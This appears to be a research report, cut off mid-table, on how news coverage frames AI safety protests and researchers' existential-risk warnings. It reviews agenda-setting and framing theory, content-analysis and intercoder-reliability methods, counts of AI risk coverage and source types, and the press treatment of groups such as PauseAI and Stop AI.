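# How press coverage shapes public attention to AI safety protests and researchers' warnings

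## The protests, the warnings and how news can affect opinion

Since 2023, small groups of activists have protested outside the offices of companies that build frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose AI models. Over the same period, AI researchers, including employees of those companies, have publicly warned of existential risk, the chance that AI causes human extinction or a permanent loss of human control. Very few people see the protests in person or read the warnings where they first appear. Nearly everyone else learns of them from the news, if at all. It is hard to establish whether that coverage changes what people think or what governments do, and communication scholars have argued over versions of this question for more than fifty years.

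### Who protests, and who warns

PauseAI began in Utrecht in May 2023. Goldman (2026) reports in the Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* that its founder, Joep Meindertsma, took the name from an open letter published in March 2023 by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that is now PauseAI's largest single funder. PauseAI wants a worldwide halt to frontier development until people know how to do it safely and under democratic control. It does not oppose the use of existing AI. Protesters who march under its name accept a code of conduct that commits them to nonviolence and to obeying the law. Holly Elmore leads a separate organization, PauseAI US.

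Sam Kirchner and Guido Reichstadter were involved in PauseAI but wanted to break the law peacefully. "I kicked them out," Elmore told Goldman, and they started Stop AI in 2024. Stop AI demands a permanent ban instead of the pause PauseAI wants, and it wants governments to destroy all existing models at or above the level of GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. Its members are best known for blocking company entrances. Transformer's *A brief guide to the groups protesting over AI* mentions three arrests for this at OpenAI in February 2025. Stop AI has since said that it removed both founders in 2025.

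The coalitions of 2026 are broader, and most of them combine existential risk with more immediate complaints. In Britain, a former film story editor and a co-founder of the climate group Extinction Rebellion set up Pull the Plug, which calls for legally binding citizens' assemblies on AI. It joined PauseAI early in 2026 for a London march that drew about 300 people at its peak, according to Transformer's *‘Scream if you want to move slower!’*. Speakers on extinction alternated with speakers on corporate power and other harms. In San Francisco, Stop The AI Race (2026) has one demand, that the head of every major AI company publicly commit to a pause if the others pause too. Irreplaceable, the broadest of these alliances, began in August 2026. Its founders were climate activists, leaders of civil rights organizations and national labor unions, as KQED's *Freeze AI Now* (2026) reports, and its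 partners include the Women's March and National Nurses United. Turnout has not kept pace with the list of partners. Irreplaceable's October walkout covered 50 US cities and campuses, but only about two dozen people came to OpenAI's office in San Francisco.

Researchers' warnings take more varied forms. Some researchers sign open letters, give interviews or post their own odds of catastrophe on social media. Others resign and say why, as Jacob Coxon did when he left Anthropic in September 2026. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares wrote a book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, whose website recruits readers for a *March to Stop Superintelligence* in Washington. The warnings and the protests are hard to separate. Irreplaceable's *National Walkout to Freeze AI* reprints statements by researchers at Anthropic and OpenAI above its petition, and Coxon was in the crowd outside Anthropic in November.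 Counting news stories about warnings and protests separately will miss some of this overlap.

### From an event to a policy

For a protest or warning to affect policy through the news, several things have to happen in order. Journalists choose it from the day's events and describe it. People notice the story and remember some of it. Some of them change their minds or come to care more. Officials see the change and act.

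Campaigners base their own plans on versions of this chain, assuming that each step will lead to the next. Stop AI says its protests are meant to raise public awareness. It hopes to draw 3.5 percent of the population into peaceful protest, a threshold it takes from research on the overthrow of tyrannical governments. Irreplaceable's *Our Plan* starts with building a base of supporters in 2026, moves to an election year in which politicians cannot avoid the issue, and ends with binding federal rules by the start of 2030. The discussion of *One year of PauseAI UK* includes a scenario in which protests double in size every seven months until a million people march in Westminster, dominate the headlines and force the prime minister to open talks on a pause. Starting from 300 marchers in early 2026, protests growing at that rate would reach a million people around the end of 2032.

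A protest can attract coverage without changing public opinion or policy. Suppose forty people sit down across the entrance of an AI company on the morning it reports its earnings. Business reporters are already there, so three national outlets run the story. But each story opens with police carrying people away, and the protesters' demand, an outside audit of every new model, appears in the ninth paragraph or not at all. A week later, more people know that there was a protest at the company, but no more people know why, and support for audits hasn't changed. Even if support had risen by five points, legislators might still have had other priorities.

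Concerns about AI risk can also reach policymakers without press coverage first changing public opinion. PauseAI's *Respectful dialogue will create the conditions for an AI pause* describes decision makers who learn about AI risk directly from constituents and the group's own events. Officials also read the news, and may act on a story that had little effect on the wider public. A new law after a wave of coverage is therefore weak evidence that the coverage changed public opinion, or that public opinion produced the law.

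### Agenda-setting

The best-known account of how news affects the public is agenda-setting, the effect of coverage on which issues people think are important, rather than on their opinions about those issues. In 1963, the political scientist Bernard Cohen called the press "stunningly successful in telling its readers what to think about". Evidence for the effect came later, from the 1968 US presidential campaign.

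*The Agenda-Setting Function of Mass Media* (McCombs and Shaw, 1972) compared what voters in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, thought important with what their news sources had emphasized. The researchers drew names at random from the voter rolls of five precincts and kept only people who had not yet firmly chosen a candidate, reasoning that campaign news was most likely to affect them. They completed 100 interviews between September 18 and October 6, asking each person to name the two or three main things the government should concentrate on, regardless of what politicians were saying. Over nearly the same weeks, they coded political news from the nine outlets that supplied almost all of the town's political information: four newspapers from Durham and Raleigh, the New York Times, Time, Newsweek, and the evening news on NBC and CBS. They classified stories as major or minor by length and position.

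The voters' priorities matched the emphasis of the major stories almost perfectly, with a correlation of .967, where 1 means that the two rise and fall exactly together. For minor stories the correlation was .979. McCombs and Shaw then looked at the 45 respondents who leaned toward a candidate, to see whether they had simply absorbed their own side's news. In 18 of 24 comparisons, their priorities were closer to the news as a whole than to the news about their own party.

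Those figures are weaker evidence than they look. The study's tables name only five issues, and two of them, foreign policy and law and order, made up most of the coverage of the five. With so few points, a correlation will be very high whenever the public puts the same two issues on top by a similar margin. Correlations for single outlets varied from .96 for major stories in the New York Times to .30 for Time and Newsweek. McCombs and Shaw wrote that the correlations were consistent with agenda-setting but did not prove it.

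The study measured salience among voters, meaning how readily an issue comes to mind and how it ranks against others. McCombs explains that pollsters usually measure it with a variation on a long-standing Gallup question about the most important problem facing the country. A person can be quite worried about AI and still answer "the economy", so concern about AI may grow for some time before it shows up in the answers.

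### Framing

Later research moved from studying which issues get attention to studying which aspects of an issue do. *Agenda-Setting Research* (Weaver, McCombs and Shaw, 2004) describes this shift as bringing the field closer to the study of framing. Scholars still have no single agreed definition of framing (de Vreese and Lecheler, *Framing Theory*). This report follows *Framing* (Entman, 1993), which defines it as selecting some aspects of a situation and making them more salient in a text to promote a particular definition of the problem, an account of its cause, a moral judgment or a remedy. A story need not do all four.

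Two reporters could cover the invented sit-down in very different ways without printing anything false. One could treat it as a story about public order, in which the problem is a blocked entrance, the cause is the protesters and the remedy is police action. The other could write about a company that builds systems it may not be able to control, with commercial rivalry as the cause and an audit as the remedy.

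Entman cited an experiment by the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky as evidence that framing can change choices. They asked people to choose between two programs against a disease expected to kill 600. When the options were described in terms of lives saved, 72 percent preferred saving 200 people for certain to a one-in-three chance of saving everyone. When the options were described in terms of deaths, only 22 percent chose the same certain option, now worded as 400 people dying. Both versions gave the same facts, whereas two news articles about an AI protest normally differ in what they include as well as in how they word it. A reader who reacts differently to the two articles may therefore be responding to the information rather than the framing.

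Entman cautioned that readers may overlook something a text makes prominent if it does not fit their existing beliefs, yet may remember a passing mention that does. Counting the frames in AI coverage therefore does not show that they influenced anyone.

### What journalists leave out, and how they describe the rest

Selection bias in news is the tendency of the press to report some kinds of events and not others. To measure it, a researcher needs to compare the coverage with a separate list of protests, drawn from police records or organizers' calendars, because the articles leave out the events that went unreported. Selection depends partly on the news peg, the event that gives a reporter a reason to run a story now. Anthropic's stock market debut on November 19, 2026, was a news peg for the protest outside its headquarters that day.

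Description bias is distortion in how journalists describe an event they do report. It can affect even simple facts, such as the size of a crowd. Before a San Francisco march in March 2026, Trazzi (2026), in *Michaël Trazzi's Quick takes*, expected about 140 people. Campbell (2026), in *SF protesters call for AI pause at Anthropic, OpenAI, xAI*, wrote of dozens. Both could be accurate about the same crowd, but they give different impressions of its size.

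In the protest paradigm, reporters dwell on protesters' appearance, on disruption and on clashes with police, and neglect what the protesters want. Two local reports of the November protest at Anthropic fit this pattern in part. KQED's *Four Arrests in San Francisco Protest Outside Anthropic Headquarters After IPO* (2026) and Pho's *S.F. protesters arrested at Anthropic HQ during IPO day* (2026) both put the arrests in the headline. But KQED's second paragraph gives the protesters' fears, and the article soon reports a specific demand, a ban on AI that designs its own successors. Someone who read only the headline would miss both, which is a reason to code headlines and full texts separately.

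Campaign coverage, like protest coverage, often focuses on the contest and gives little attention to the substance. In McCombs and Shaw's sample, nearly half of the major campaign stories concerned campaign events or analysis of the campaign.

### Why coverage and concern can rise together

Suppose that news stories about AI risk double over a year and the share of people who worry about AI rises by ten points. The stories may have caused the worry. Or the worry may have come first and editors responded to it, which would be reverse causation. A third possibility is that both had a common cause. If an AI system broke into a hospital's computers, for example, the event would make news and a single report of it could be enough to frighten people, so the number of further stories might matter very little.

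McCombs and Shaw tried to answer both objections. They argued against a common cause on the grounds that voters had almost no way of following a presidential campaign except through the news, so voters and the press could not be responding separately to the same events. They argued against reverse causation by citing studies in which journalists and audiences disagreed about what was newsworthy, and by noting that none of the nine outlets was based in Chapel Hill. This second argument is fairly good for one small town but weaker for a national press with a national audience. The first shows that information reached voters through the news, but not that the amount of coverage, rather than the seriousness of what was covered, set their priorities.

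It also carries over poorly to AI, which people encounter at work, at school and on their electricity bills. The London march took place in a week when Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon dominated the headlines, but the marchers Transformer's reporter asked about the dispute had not been following it. Several, including illustrators who feared that AI would replace them, talked about their own trades instead. A few conversations at one march prove little about the public, but these marchers were alarmed enough to demonstrate and had not taken their concerns from that week's biggest AI story. Irreplaceable plans on the assumption that the anger is "already here".

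Real events make the causes even harder to separate. The attempted firebombing of the home of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, in April 2026 brought PauseAI and Stop AI into the news, though both condemned it and said the suspect had never been a member. If opinion of AI activists shifted that month, the crime, the coverage of the crime and the coverage of the groups could each have contributed. The November protest poses a milder version of the same problem because it fell on the day of the largest stock offering on record, which would have put AI on front pages even without the protest.

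Some kinds of evidence are better than others at showing whether coverage changes opinion. Article counts show what journalists printed, but not how it affected readers. Polls taken before and after a burst of coverage can show that opinion changed, and if the change began before the coverage, that is evidence against the coverage as the cause. Polls cannot rule out that other events drove both the coverage and the change in opinion, because everyone polled lived through the same events. Interviewing the same people repeatedly and asking what they read helps somewhat, though people who already worry about AI probably choose to read more about it.

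Random assignment deals with both problems. In a survey experiment, researchers randomly decide who reads which text, so neither earlier worry nor outside events can explain a difference between the groups. But the setting is less realistic, because participants read an article when asked to and usually answer questions minutes later. Researchers can get closer to ordinary life by comparing similar protests that happened to fall on different news days, such as one on a quiet day and another on the day of an earthquake. If the protest crowded out of the news changed opinion less, coverage is the likely reason. Protests against AI are still too few and too small for many such comparisons, so studies of older and larger movements are useful even though their causes differ.

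Studying how coverage affects policy requires yet another method, because a government passes a given law only once and researchers can't observe what would have happened without the coverage. They use process tracing, which means checking each step that should link the coverage to the decision: whether officials knew of the story, whether they mentioned it when they had no audience to please, and whether the bill was drafted before the story ran.

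## How news stories frame AI risk: counts of articles and sources

Some critics of AI journalism say that reporters repeat whatever AI companies tell them, while others say that reporters frighten people with killer robots. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* discusses both complaints. The machine-learning researcher Zachary Lipton once called AI coverage "sensationalised crap", and the independent researcher Nirit Weiss-Blatt writes of an "AI panic" in which talk of future extinction draws attention away from present problems such as discrimination. Nielsen, a communication scholar who worked on one of the main British studies, thinks the research mostly supports the first complaint, because it shows that industry leads the coverage and that journalists often take its claims at face value. Anyone can find articles that fit either view, so researchers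 have tried to settle the matter by counting articles and sources.

### How a content analysis works

A content analysis turns a large number of articles into numbers by applying fixed rules to each one. Researchers first choose outlets, dates and search terms to get a sample. Chuan, Tsai and Cho (2019), in *Framing Artificial Intelligence in American Newspapers*, searched five US newspapers for the phrase "artificial intelligence" from January 2009 to mid-September 2018 and found 2,485 articles. They couldn't read that many closely, so they drew 399 at random, in proportion to how many each newspaper had published each year. The New York Times had published well over half of the articles, so the results mostly describe that newspaper.

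Researchers next write a codebook, a list of questions that coders must answer about every article, with a definition for each possible answer. Chuan and colleagues had coders record each article's main topic, the risks and benefits it mentioned, how specifically it discussed them, and what kinds of people it quoted. Small changes to these questions can change the results a lot. For example, a phone review with one joke about the Terminator will count if coders record any mention of existential risk, but not if they record only the main topic.

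Finally, two or more people separately code some of the same articles to check that they get the same answers using the rules. The obvious measure is the percentage of articles on which they agree, but it can be misleading when a category is rare. Suppose two coders read 100 articles and each marks 15 as being about existential risk, but only 10 articles are marked by both. They agree on 90% of all the articles, but on only half of the 20 that at least one of them marked.

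| | Coder B: existential risk | Coder B: other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder A: existential risk | 10 | 5 | 15 |
| Coder A: other | 5 | 80 | 85 |
| Total | 15 | 85 | 100 |

The coders gave the same answer for 10 + 80 = 90 articles, so raw agreement is 90 percent. But they would have agreed often even if each had picked 15 articles at random. Both would have marked an article as existential risk with probability 0.15 × 0.15 = 0.0225, and both would have marked it as something else with probability 0.85 × 0.85 = 0.7225, which makes 0.745 in total. Cohen's kappa measures how much of the remaining room for agreement the coders actually filled:

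κ = (0.90 − 0.745) / (1 − 0.745) = 0.155 / 0.255 ≈ 0.61

Kappa is 1 when coders always agree and 0 when they agree no more often than expected by chance. Here the kappa of 0.61 is a much better guide to reliability than the 90 percent agreement rate, because the coders disagreed on 10 of the 20 articles that at least one of them had marked.

Researchers use several such coefficients, and the same value can indicate different levels of agreement. Brennan and Prediger's version assumes that a guessing coder would choose every answer equally often. For the invented articles, this gives a chance agreement of 0.5 and a coefficient of 0.80. Chuan and colleagues used a formula by Perreault and Leigh, which for a yes-or-no question is the square root of Brennan and Prediger's coefficient, or 0.89 in this example. The average of 0.8 that Chuan and colleagues reported therefore indicates weaker agreement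 than a Cohen's kappa of 0.8 would, especially for a rare category such as threats to human existence.

More recent studies leave most of the coding to software, usually after testing it on articles that people have coded. Researchers often report the test result as an F1 score, which has a maximum of 1 and combines precision (what share of the articles the software put in a category belong there) with recall (what share of the articles that belong there it found).

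### Coverage before ChatGPT

*An Industry-Led Debate*, a 2018 British study by Brennen and Nielsen, covered eight months of reporting in six mainstream outlets. According to Nielsen's later summary, nearly 60 percent of the articles were about industry products, initiatives or announcements. Right-leaning outlets emphasized economics and geopolitics, while left-leaning ones emphasized ethics and discrimination.

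American newspapers covered business just as much, but their coverage was not especially one-sided. Chuan and colleagues found at least one benefit of AI in 52.9 percent of articles and at least one risk in 47.6 percent. The most common risks were the technology's shortcomings, job losses and threats to privacy. Articles that mentioned a threat to human existence tended to be vague about it. Coverage of ethics grew quickly at the end of the period, from 8.1 percent of articles in 2017 to 26.8 percent in 2018.

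Saba Rebecca Brause and colleagues later reviewed 30 published studies of AI coverage and found "largely positive evaluations and economic framing" (quoted by Nielsen). The studies overlap, so they provide less evidence than their number suggests. Ryazanov, Öhman and Björklund (2024), in *How ChatGPT Changed the Media's Narratives on AI*, point out that the New York Times is the dominant source of articles in several of the largest studies, and that most of the research covers only American or British outlets.

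*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) covers 208 articles published in the New York Times, the Washington Post and the Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, so its sample ends five months before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Three graduate students judged whether each article gave more weight to AI's benefits or to its costs. Benefits dominated in 46 percent of the articles and costs in 37 percent.

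That balance depends heavily on one newspaper, the Journal, which published 100 of the 208 articles. Benefits dominated in 58 percent of the Journal's articles, compared with 38 percent at the Times and 29 percent at the Post. Without the Journal, the result reverses, with costs dominating in 46 percent of the other 108 articles and benefits in 34 percent.

Even the critical articles had little to do with existential risk. The usual criticism was that AI did not work well enough, and more than half of all the articles mentioned its shortcomings. Only a few mentioned a threat to humanity's existence. Terms such as "superintelligence" rarely appeared, and journalists who used them mostly criticized them as hype.

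### What changed after ChatGPT

Ryazanov and colleagues compared news coverage of AI in the six months before ChatGPT's release on November 30, 2022, with coverage in the six months after. They avoided paywalled newspapers and collected 5,846 articles from 18 of the world's most visited English-language news sites, including the BBC, Fox News, the Daily Mail and the Times of India. The average number of articles rose from 132 a month to 842, a little over sixfold, although they describe the increase as tenfold in the paper's abstract.

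Their software labeled the "semantic frames" in each sentence that mentioned AI. These are much narrower than frames in Entman's sense. The verb "warn", for instance, evokes a frame called Warning, with places for a speaker and a topic, whether the journalist respects the warning or mocks it. Warning's share of all frames tripled after ChatGPT. Since the volume of coverage also grew more than sixfold, the number of warnings must have grown far more than sixfold. The share of articles with at least one frame related to danger rose less steeply, from 37.7 to 44.8 percent.

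To find out what the dangers were, two annotators read 200 danger-related sentences from the six months before ChatGPT's release and 200 from the six months after. One found that AI was the source of the danger in 35 percent of the earlier sentences and 64 percent of the later ones. The other's figures were 31 and 67.5 percent. Concrete misuse, such as fraud and cheating in exams, accounted for much of the increase. Sentences about broad or unspecified threats from AI roughly doubled, but made up only 28 percent of the later sentences by one annotator's count and 30.5 percent by the other's. More warnings therefore do not necessarily mean more coverage of existential risk. The later six months also include the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of ChatGPT's release from the effect of the letter.

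Headlines moved in the same direction. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) analyzed 1,682 of them from ten European and American newspapers over the same twelve months and found that negative sentiment rose by 59 percent while positive sentiment fell by 26 percent. Its index of "AI anxiety," based on features of the wording, rose by 61 percent in regional papers and fell by 7 percent in national ones, so readers of regional papers had better grounds for complaining of alarmism. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of newspapers in the United States, the Netherlands and Brazil up to September 2023 that also found the reporting more critical than complaints about hype suggest.

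### How much of the coverage concerns existential risk

The largest count of existential risk stories is in *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms*, by Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025). They gathered English-language online articles published in 27 countries between January 2022 and October 2024, and used OpenAI's GPT-4o to summarize every negative effect of AI that each article described. GPT-4o found negative effects in 16,312 articles and then sorted the effects into categories.

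| Category of risk | Share of the 16,312 articles |
|---|---|
| Societal (job losses, election deception) | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related (privacy, bias, copyright) | 32.9% |
| Cognitive (over-reliance, mental health) | 14.2% |
| Content safety (abuse material, weapons instructions) | 8.3% |
| Existential (extinction, loss of control) | 7.2% |
| Environmental | 1.9% |

Existential risk ranked fifth of six categories, appearing in 7.2 percent of the 16,312 articles that mentioned any harm. That is about 1,170 articles, or fewer than 3 in 100 of the 42,853 AI articles the researchers collected.

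These figures are approximate. Two human coders agreed almost perfectly on a test set of 1,060 effects (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.97). GPT-4o matched them much less closely, with an average F1 score of 0.60, and put about 15 percent of the test effects in plainly wrong categories. The researchers therefore kept only the six of their twelve categories in which GPT-4o found at least 70 percent of what the human coders had found, so fifth place means fifth out of those six.

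Across all regions, right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 percent of articles, compared with 6.8 percent for left-leaning outlets. European outlets mentioned it in 9.0 percent of articles, and North American outlets in 6.7 percent.

The best source on political differences within the United States is a companion study. *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025) examined 12,385 articles from six countries, 7,893 of them American. The articles came from the same database and the same months, so the two studies do not confirm each other independently. GPT-4o did much better with this study's seven categories, scoring 0.90, but none of the seven is existential risk. The nearest category, safety failures and limitations, covers both unreliable chatbots and human extinction, and it appeared in 20 percent of American articles. Within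 that category, left-leaning outlets tended to write about systems that work badly, such as a chatbot whose guardrails break easily, while right-leaning outlets concentrated on mass harm, extinction and loss of control over civilization.

The researchers gave examples of that contrast but did not count how often it occurred, and only about 460 of the American articles came from right-leaning outlets. They have firmer figures for other risks. Discrimination and toxic content came up in 36.1 percent of articles from right-leaning outlets and 24.9 percent from left-leaning ones, although the right often meant bias against conservatives and the left often meant bias against people of color. If these differences persist, existential risk may be unusual among AI issues in that conservative outlets already cover it without first having to turn it into a complaint about the left.

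Both studies miss much of the news behind paywalls. Because of paywalls and dead links, the researchers retrieved about a quarter of the articles they sought for the 27-country study and 17.5 percent for the six-country study.

### Coverage in 2025 and 2026

The latest figures come from CARMA, a company that sells media measurement, because academic studies take years to appear. *Perceptions of AI* (Sanchis, 2026) covers 6,006 articles from 500 leading outlets in 45 national markets between January and June 2026. The share of positive articles fell from 57 percent in 2025 to 47 percent, and the share of negative ones rose from 13 to 28 percent. Some of that change may come from a difference in the samples, since the 2025 count covered 37 markets, according to CARMA's *OpenAI owns the AI conversation*.

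The share of negative coverage more than doubled, but the coverage did not shift toward existential risk. According to Sanchis, loss of human oversight was the leading risk in 2025, but cybercrime, misinformation, surveillance and autonomous weapons had overtaken it by 2026. Sanchis calls the risk coverage "moderate rather than alarmist". The report is written for public relations staff, and its figures stop before the researchers' warnings that were widely covered in September 2026.

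Coverage is also mildly positive in narrower counts from the same period. The Constructive Institute's *AI in Danish Business Media Coverage in 2025* (2026) covers 498 Danish articles about AI in companies, and its coders rated 47 percent of them positive. The choice of subject probably explains some of the positive ratings, because a story about a company adopting AI is usually about something the company wanted to do.

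Readers may also see more frightening stories about AI even as those stories make up a smaller share of AI news. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a public monitor of AI incidents reported in the media. It notes that these incidents have been getting more attention but have fallen as a share of all AI news.

### Whom reporters quote

Nearly every study finds that people from industry are prominent in AI news, but estimates of how prominent range from 13 to 75 percent, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

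The low figure comes from *Voices and media frames in the public debate on artificial intelligence* (Zai, Rohrbach and Hänggli Fricker, 2025). Eleven coders read 1,588 articles published between November 2020 and November 2022 in eight newspapers from the United States, Britain, Germany and Switzerland. For each interpretation of AI in an article, they recorded who offered it.

| Study | What the researchers counted | Industry's share |
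|---|---|---|
| Brennen and Nielsen, UK, 2018 | Individual sources | 33% |
| Chuan and colleagues, US, 2009–2018 | Articles quoting anyone from business | 65% |
| Vicsek and colleagues, US, 2021–2022 | Articles quoting anyone now at a company | 75% |
| Zai and colleagues, four countries, 2020–2022 | Interpretations of AI | 13% |
| Sanchis, 45 markets, 2026 | Leading groups of commentators | 55% |

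An article that quotes one executive and four academics counts fully toward the 65 and 75 percent, but in a count of sources like the British one, only one of its five sources is an executive. The 13 percent is low because journalists supplied 62.6 percent of the interpretations. Excluding journalists, business people supplied about 36 percent and scientists about 31 percent, so the British and four-country results are closer than they look. The 2026 figure combines chief executives, who were 30 percent of commentators, with other senior executives, who were 25 percent. Academics made up 14 percent, and nonprofits and think tanks 3 percent.

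Zai and colleagues also had software analyze their articles, and the results show that automated counts can mislead. The software identified politicians as the most frequent speakers, at 32.8 percent, while human coders put them at 3.2 percent. The software had counted people who were the grammatical subject of a sentence, whether or not they were explaining anything about AI. The two methods also disagreed about tone. In stories that treated AI as a matter of progress, the most common kind, human coders found mostly favorable views and the software found mostly unfavorable ones.

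Articles differ in tone depending on whom they quote. Vicsek and colleagues checked whether the people quoted had a stake in the AI product under discussion, counting university researchers who were developing it as having one. Benefits dominated in 71 percent of articles that quoted only people with a stake, and in 12 percent of those that quoted no one with a stake. Some of this gap must reflect the subject, because a product launch gives a reporter good news and a developer to quote. But reporters also had some freedom over tone. Among articles that quoted only people with a stake, costs still dominated in 38 percent at the New York Times, where journalists added their own criticism, and in 7 percent at the Wall Street Journal.

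Activists appeared in only 8 of the 208 articles, 7 of which stressed AI's downsides. Former employees of technology companies appeared in 32, and downsides dominated in 56 percent of those. PauseAI did not yet exist, so the figures don't show how reporters treat its members. But they do suggest that people who leave an AI company and criticize it have gotten into elite newspapers more easily than people who protest outside one.

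### Uncritical or alarmist?

The complaints that industry leads the coverage and that the coverage is alarmist conflict less than they seem to, partly because they rest on different periods and outlets. Much of the evidence for industry's lead is from before ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and much of the evidence of alarm is from the months just after. The Wall Street Journal made the pre-ChatGPT American sample look favorable, whereas regional papers raised the index of anxiety in headlines.

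The complaints also concern different parts of an article. Industry influences which stories are covered and who is quoted, while alarm appears in particular sentences and headlines. An article can begin with a product launch, quote three executives and have a headline about the end of humanity. The headline may even come from something the executives said. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has warned of catastrophic risks from AI, and his share of the coverage given to AI leaders rose from 4 percent in CARMA's 2025 count to 17 percent in the first half of 2026. A story built around one of his warnings would be both industry-led and alarming, which is partly why some critics dismiss such warnings as marketing.

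Extinction does not dominate AI news, since it appears in 7 percent of articles about AI's harms, while societal risks appear in 51 percent. This weakens the distraction argument, the claim that attention to existential risk draws concern away from harms AI does today, at least as an account of how newspapers divide their space. It does not refute the argument, because we cannot tell from these shares what reporters would otherwise have written. The press was also far from unanimous in its enthusiasm for AI, since almost half of the American articles from 2009 to 2018 mentioned a risk.

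Better sampling would not settle whether coverage is "uncritical" or "alarmist." Those are judgments about accuracy, and tone is a poor measure of accuracy, since a favorable article may have checked every claim a company made and a frightening one may describe the danger correctly. To call coverage alarmist, a critic has to know roughly how dangerous AI is, and researchers, companies and protesters disagree about that. The counts support narrower conclusions: industry has long had the largest or nearly the largest share of outside voices, coverage has become more negative since ChatGPT, and existential risk has remained a small part of it.

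### Who pays for the reporting

Some publishers now have financial ties to the AI companies they cover. Since 2023, OpenAI has signed agreements to use material from the Associated Press, Axel Springer, the Financial Times, News Corp and the Washington Post, among others. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for using its articles without permission. A publisher in either position has an interest in how the public sees AI companies, which is a reason for suspicion but not evidence that any story changed.

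News Corp, which owns the Wall Street Journal, signed a deal with OpenAI in May 2024, about two years after the sample studied by Vicsek and colleagues ends. The deal therefore cannot explain why the Journal was the most favorable of the three newspapers in that study. Its business readership is a likelier reason. The Washington Post, the most critical of the three, signed with OpenAI in April 2025. A reasonable test would compare each paper's coverage before and after its deal, with papers that had no deal as a control. None of these content analyses recorded whether a publisher had such an agreement, and most of their samples end before the first large ones. For now, the best-documented link between industry and news content is through the sources reporters choose to quote.

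People who think the press is alarmist point to a different set of funders. The Tarbell Center for AI Journalism, a nonprofit, pays for fellows to cover AI in established newsrooms and gives grants for reporting. Its donors include Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, a foundation that also spends heavily on reducing catastrophic risks from AI. Tarbell also publishes Transformer, the outlet that covered the London march. Critics object that such funding lets donors raise the profile of existential risk under a trusted news organization's name. Tarbell says its donors have no say over what fellows write.

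The money almost certainly increases the amount of AI reporting. Whether it also changes the content of the stories is unknown, because the content analyses did not record who paid the reporter either. Researchers could compare fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat in the same newsroom, using coders who cannot see the bylines. Even a clear difference would be hard to interpret, because reporters who already worry about AI are probably more likely to apply for an AI fellowship and might have written the same stories without one.

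## How small AI protests get into the business and technology press

Journalists ignore most small protests. The best figures come from Washington, D.C., where police kept records of demonstrations whether or not a reporter came. In *Images of protest*, McCarthy, McPhail and Smith (1996) compared those records for 1982 and 1991 with coverage in the New York Times and the Washington Post and on three national television networks. The best predictors of coverage were the demonstration's size and how much attention the press was already paying to its issue.

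According to *Selektionskriterien in der Berichterstattung von Fernsehen und Zeitungen*, a German-language article on the same events, the authorities approved 1,209 demonstrations in 1982 and 1,856 in 1991. More than half had fewer than 25 participants. *From Protest to Agenda-Building* (Smith, McCarthy and colleagues, 2001) puts the share that got any media attention at roughly 2 percent. Demonstrations against US intervention in Latin America were common, but journalists covered only eight of them. Protests about the Gulf War had a better chance of coverage in 1991, because the war was already in the news every day.

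Judging by size alone, twenty people protesting outside an AI company should expect no coverage, but AI has been in the news almost constantly since ChatGPT's release, which should help them. The Washington researchers also looked only at national news organizations, and much of the coverage of AI protests has been in local and specialist outlets.

Research on British climate protests gives a better idea of which tactics and targets attract reporters. Researchers collected 412 online articles mentioning Extinction Rebellion that the BBC and the 15 most popular British newspapers published between November 2022 and early May 2023. They measured coverage by multiplying each article's length by the share of it about the group. Legal actions got more coverage than illegal ones, contrary to the researchers' prediction, although the difference was statistically significant only when they included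 articles mainly about other groups. Actions against industry got more coverage than actions against other targets, and actions in London got more than those elsewhere.

Three protests in April 2023 complicate the result about legality. Extinction Rebellion brought tens of thousands of people to central London for a peaceful event lasting several days. Two protesters from Just Stop Oil disrupted a major snooker tournament, and Animal Rising disrupted the Grand National horse race. Each disruption drew at least as much coverage as the legal gathering, and the coverage was more negative. The researchers suggest that the disruptions drew so much coverage partly because both sporting events were already on television.

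Unlike the Washington police records, the British sample can't show which actions the press ignored completely.

### Eight AI protests that made the news

In May 2024, WIRED reported on about 20 people protesting outside a government department in London, a week before an international AI summit in Seoul. The next protests to get much attention from the technology press were even smaller. In September 2025, Stop AI's co-founder Guido Reichstadter began a hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco office and delivered a letter asking its chief executive, Dario Amodei, to stop developing frontier AI. Michaël Trazzi, a former AI safety researcher, then began his own outside Google DeepMind in London. Business Insider and The Verge covered the strikes. Reichstadter stopped after 30 days, according to *A Hunger Strike Against Self-Improving AI Is Happening* (Davis, 2026), an article on the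 technology site Gizmodo.

The marches of 2026 were larger. A press release from PauseAI (2026) called the February march in London the largest protest ever held specifically about AI and said more than 300 people walked from OpenAI's office to those of Google and Meta. Intelligibberish's *Anti-AI Protest Movement Grows* (2026) put the number at 500 in its headline. Organizers have an incentive to report a large crowd, so their lower figure is more believable. Hunter's *Hundreds protest OpenAI, Anthropic, and Google in San Francisco* (2026), published by the local news site Mission Local, reported that hundreds of people marched between AI companies' offices there in July.

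On November 19, Anthropic's first day of trading, more than 100 people gathered at its headquarters and police arrested about four of them. Local television covered it in *Anthropic's Wall Street debut met with protests in San Francisco* (Katsuyama, 2026). On November 23, 22-year-old Elliot Callender began a hunger strike at the same building. Tom's Hardware, a site about computer parts, reported it in *Activists enter third day of hunger strike outside Anthropic's San Francisco HQ* (Ferreira, 2026), and TechSpot published *Hunger strike outside Anthropic HQ enters third day* (2026) the same day.

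| Protest | Turnout | Tactic | News peg | Outlets | What the headline led with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| London, May 2024 | About 20 | Rally | AI summit in Seoul | WIRED | Protesters' disagreement over tactics |
| San Francisco and London, September 2025 | One or two people at each office | Hunger strikes | None obvious | Business Insider, The Verge | The hunger strikes |
| London, February 2026 | About 300 | March | None obvious | Transformer, Intelligibberish | A slogan and the new coalition; the movement's growth |
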